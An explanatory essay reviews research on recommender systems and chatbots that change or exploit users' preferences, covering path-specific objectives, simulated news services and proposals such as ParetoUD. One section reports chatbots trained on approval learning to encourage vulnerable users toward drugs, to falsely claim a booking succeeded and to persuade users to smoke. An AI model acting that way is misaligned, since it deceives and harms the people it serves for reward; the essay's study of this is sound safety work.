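Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a software agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the shorter of two paths. The agent can take the long path, take the short path or push the person into a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward of 1, and the task ends | Reward of 1, and the task ends |
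| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, with no reward | No further reward |

A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. The researchers then treat the person's position as delicate and use a fixed baseline, so they score actions as if the person were still on the path. Barging and then taking the short path now scores 0 and the long path scores 1, so the path-specific agent takes the long path and earns 1. Its lower reward is intentional, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. If they could subtract 11 for barging, the standard agent would score −1 and the path-specific agent would still score 1.

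In this example, the designers could add that penalty. The method is for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write, such as changes in taste.

The path-specific agent still responds to where the person is. In another version, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, so it occasionally barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. But the agent also has no incentive to help the person out of the river, and a recommender trained this way would have no incentive to undo a change in taste it had caused by accident.

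### A simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each type of user has a level of loyalty and a level of interest in each type of article. In Farquhar and colleagues' version:

- The system chooses a type of article for each user who appears, and the user's interest in it determines the chance of a click.
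- A click increases that user type's loyalty by 0.03, which makes users of that type more likely to appear again.
- Seeing an article increases the user type's interest in that type of article by 0.003, whether or not anyone clicks. The simulation then rescales the user type's interests so that they can't all grow together.

The outer training loop described earlier rewarded recommenders whose past choices had made their users easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues kept the loop but changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They replaced users' actual interests in the score with the users' initial interests, the interests they would have developed if they had seen articles at random, or interests that followed a simple rule in which each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at each step.

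The simulation ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it marginally more than the others. None meaningfully reduced recommendation accuracy or affected changes in loyalty, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

Users' interests still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the system chose articles at random, because every article a user sees increases their interest in its topic. Accurate recommendations increase the drift by showing users the same topics more often.

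*Context swapping*, an earlier remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues, had a similar problem. It moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step so that the recommender can't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in their simplest tests but not in the news service. Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping slowed drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

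The experiment is good evidence that the outer loop had been exploiting preference change and that a path-specific score can reduce this. It provides little evidence of how much the method would help a real platform. The simulation's designers chose how quickly interests respond to articles, and Krueger and colleagues got consistent results only when loyalty changed faster than interests. The score could also use users' exact interests, which no company can observe.

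### Why influence remains without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. In the simulated news service, users' interests are not stable.

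A system trained this way can still change users' tastes. If the matching ranking in the opening example produced 36 minutes instead of 38, the system would choose the new ranking, which scores 37 under the path-specific objective. The objective gives no credit for changing tastes, but 30% of users would still acquire a strong taste for short clips. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying case, in which the content that best suits someone's current views also happens to radicalise them.

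*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* notes that an incentive to control one variable can lead a system to take the same actions as an incentive to control another. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change opinions might still choose divisive videos because they build loyalty, and so change opinions as much as it would with that incentive.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for it changes how people's preferences develop, even as a side effect. Under this definition, the new ranking still counts as influencing its users even when it scores best on direct gains alone. This definition seems better for judging a finished system, because users may not care whether a change in their tastes was a means to more engagement or a side effect.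 The narrower definition is more useful for finding the cause of the influence, since changing the reward can remove an incentive but not a side effect.

A company could instead penalise the recommender for moving preferences away from a baseline, as Carroll and colleagues (2022) do. The penalty also covers changes that are only side effects, but it gives the system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they would otherwise have been. Krueger and colleagues warn against confusing this with having no incentive to change people. They often prefer a system with no such incentive, because they don't want it to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

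No number of harmless actions can show that a preference is stable, though one harmful side effect is enough to show that it is unstable. A company that adopted a path-specific objective could not infer from it that users' tastes had stayed the same, so it would still need to measure them in an experiment, for instance with the randomised menus described earlier.

### What happens when the user model is wrong

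Recanting witnesses prevent experiments from identifying the path-specific objective over several steps, so Farquhar and colleagues calculate it in simulations, where they can add the missing assumptions. They also suggest that researchers could sometimes calculate bounds on it under milder assumptions.

In practice, the policy baseline draws preferences from a distribution instead of estimating what each user would have come to like. If those draws are independent of everything else that happens to the user, the score is closer to the interventional direct effect than to the natural direct effect.

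Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to change preferences, as long as the system's actions can't affect the preferences used in the score. This is an advantage over using mediation analysis to explain a past gain, where a wrong estimate gives a wrong answer. But a wrong estimate can still lead the system to choose a bad policy.

In the opening example, 20% of users would have the strong taste under the old ranking. If the company's model predicts a share p, the new ranking scores 33 + 20p minutes and the matching ranking scores 35 + 15p, so the new ranking scores higher whenever p is above 40%. A company that wrongly put the share at 60% would therefore choose the ranking that changes tastes, and would record the choice as based on direct gains alone.

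The model that predicts clicks can also restore the incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* notes that the model's predictions must not include the effect of changing users' opinions. A company that trained the model on clicks from the eighth week of the new ranking would probably break this rule, because some of those clicks would come from tastes the ranking had created, and the model would attribute them to the videos.

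The reward still includes gains made through anything the designers fail to label as delicate. In the earlier example where a new ranking gained 3 minutes through taste and 3 through habit, a system that ignored only taste would still be rewarded for getting people into the habit of opening the app at every bus stop. Such gaps matter more in training than in a one-off analysis, because the system searches for whatever raises its score.

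Users may also respond in ways the model doesn't account for. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from changing much. Someone might skip a short clip she would enjoy because she doesn't want to get used to such clips. A model that treated every skip as dislike would produce wrong estimates of both her current tastes and how she would respond to a different ranking.

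### Welcome changes and harmful direct gains

Even a perfect path-specific objective would not separate good engagement from bad, because people often welcome changes in what they want. *Constructive Alignment* points out that moral education deliberately shapes desires and public health campaigns treat a liking for cigarettes as something to change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. A music app trained on a path-specific objective would get no reward for the extra listening that came from helping someone learn to love opera.

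The direct path includes gains from exploiting impulses that people already have. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. The users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and each conversation had only one reply, so the chatbot could win approval without changing anyone's preferences.

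When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged only them. Labelling preferences as delicate would not have removed the reward for encouraging them.

Two other settings depend on which part of the user's disposition the designers label:

- A chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Users approved because they now believed something false, so a label on beliefs would cover this gain but a label on tastes would not.
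- A chatbot learned to persuade undecided users to try something harmful, such as smoking, because those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better feedback afterwards. This gain did depend on changing the user, so a path-specific objective might remove it.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated smoker is unrealistic and that their simulated feedback is plausible only for a minority of real users. Their results still show that a reward based on approval can produce harmful behaviour without any lasting change in what people want. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce this behaviour, though it improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led the chatbots to manipulate users more subtly.

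A path-specific objective also ignores losses that come through the delicate disposition. Suppose sensational thumbnails add 16 minutes of viewing, but users lose trust in the app and watch 12 minutes less, for a net gain of 4. If trust is part of the delicate disposition, this design scores 16. It would beat a design with a net gain of 11, which adds 15 minutes through better matches and loses 4 as users grow tired of the app.

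Carroll and colleagues (2024) show the same thing in a toy example where clickbait earns more at first but leaves users disillusioned. A system whose objective scores every item by the preferences people would have had without the system always chooses clickbait, because that objective leaves out the disillusionment. Ordinary long-run training would usually avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored optimising over longer periods. The company could treat trust as robust, so that losing it counted against the system, but the system would then have an incentive to raise trust by any means, including ones users would object to.

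### Can a better objective judge the change?

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for systems that can influence people's preferences. One of them, which they match to Farquhar and colleagues' method, scores each outcome by the preferences a person would probably have had if the system had done nothing. In their conspiracy example, a system with this objective correctly leaves Bob alone. But the objective fails for Derek, who has always wanted to be a poet and would hate being one. Without the system's influence, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. The objective scores outcomes by that ambition and doesn't count his unhappiness as a poet, so the best policy under it is to push him into poetry and keep him there.

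The paper's own proposal, *ParetoUD*, allows influence only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better by some of those sets of preferences without becoming worse by others.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all think staying stuck would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. In the conspiracy example, the system may only do nothing. Similarly, an AI personal trainer may not nudge a tired person into feeling energised, because the tired person objects, even though many people would be glad of the nudge afterwards.

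Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple but enough to show that none of these objectives works in every case. They also assume full knowledge of how preferences would change, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty.

Philosophers have faced the same problem when judging nudges. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew objects that manipulation can produce that judgement, as happens to Bob, and suggests requiring people's approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this test to long series of actions and has the same main weakness, since someone who hasn't yet acquired a taste may have no opinion about whether it is worth acquiring.

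Farquhar and colleagues accept that choosing what to label as delicate is ethically complicated. Their method seems most suitable where a company should not push people in any direction, as with political views, and least suitable where people use a service in order to change. A language-learning app, for example, should get credit when its users come to enjoy French films. A video app could ask people which new interests they would like to develop and reward the system only for those. It would have to ask before the system had much chance to influence the answers. Otherwise people may ask to keep the preferences the system has given them, a problem Carroll and colleagues note with retraining a system on updated preferences.
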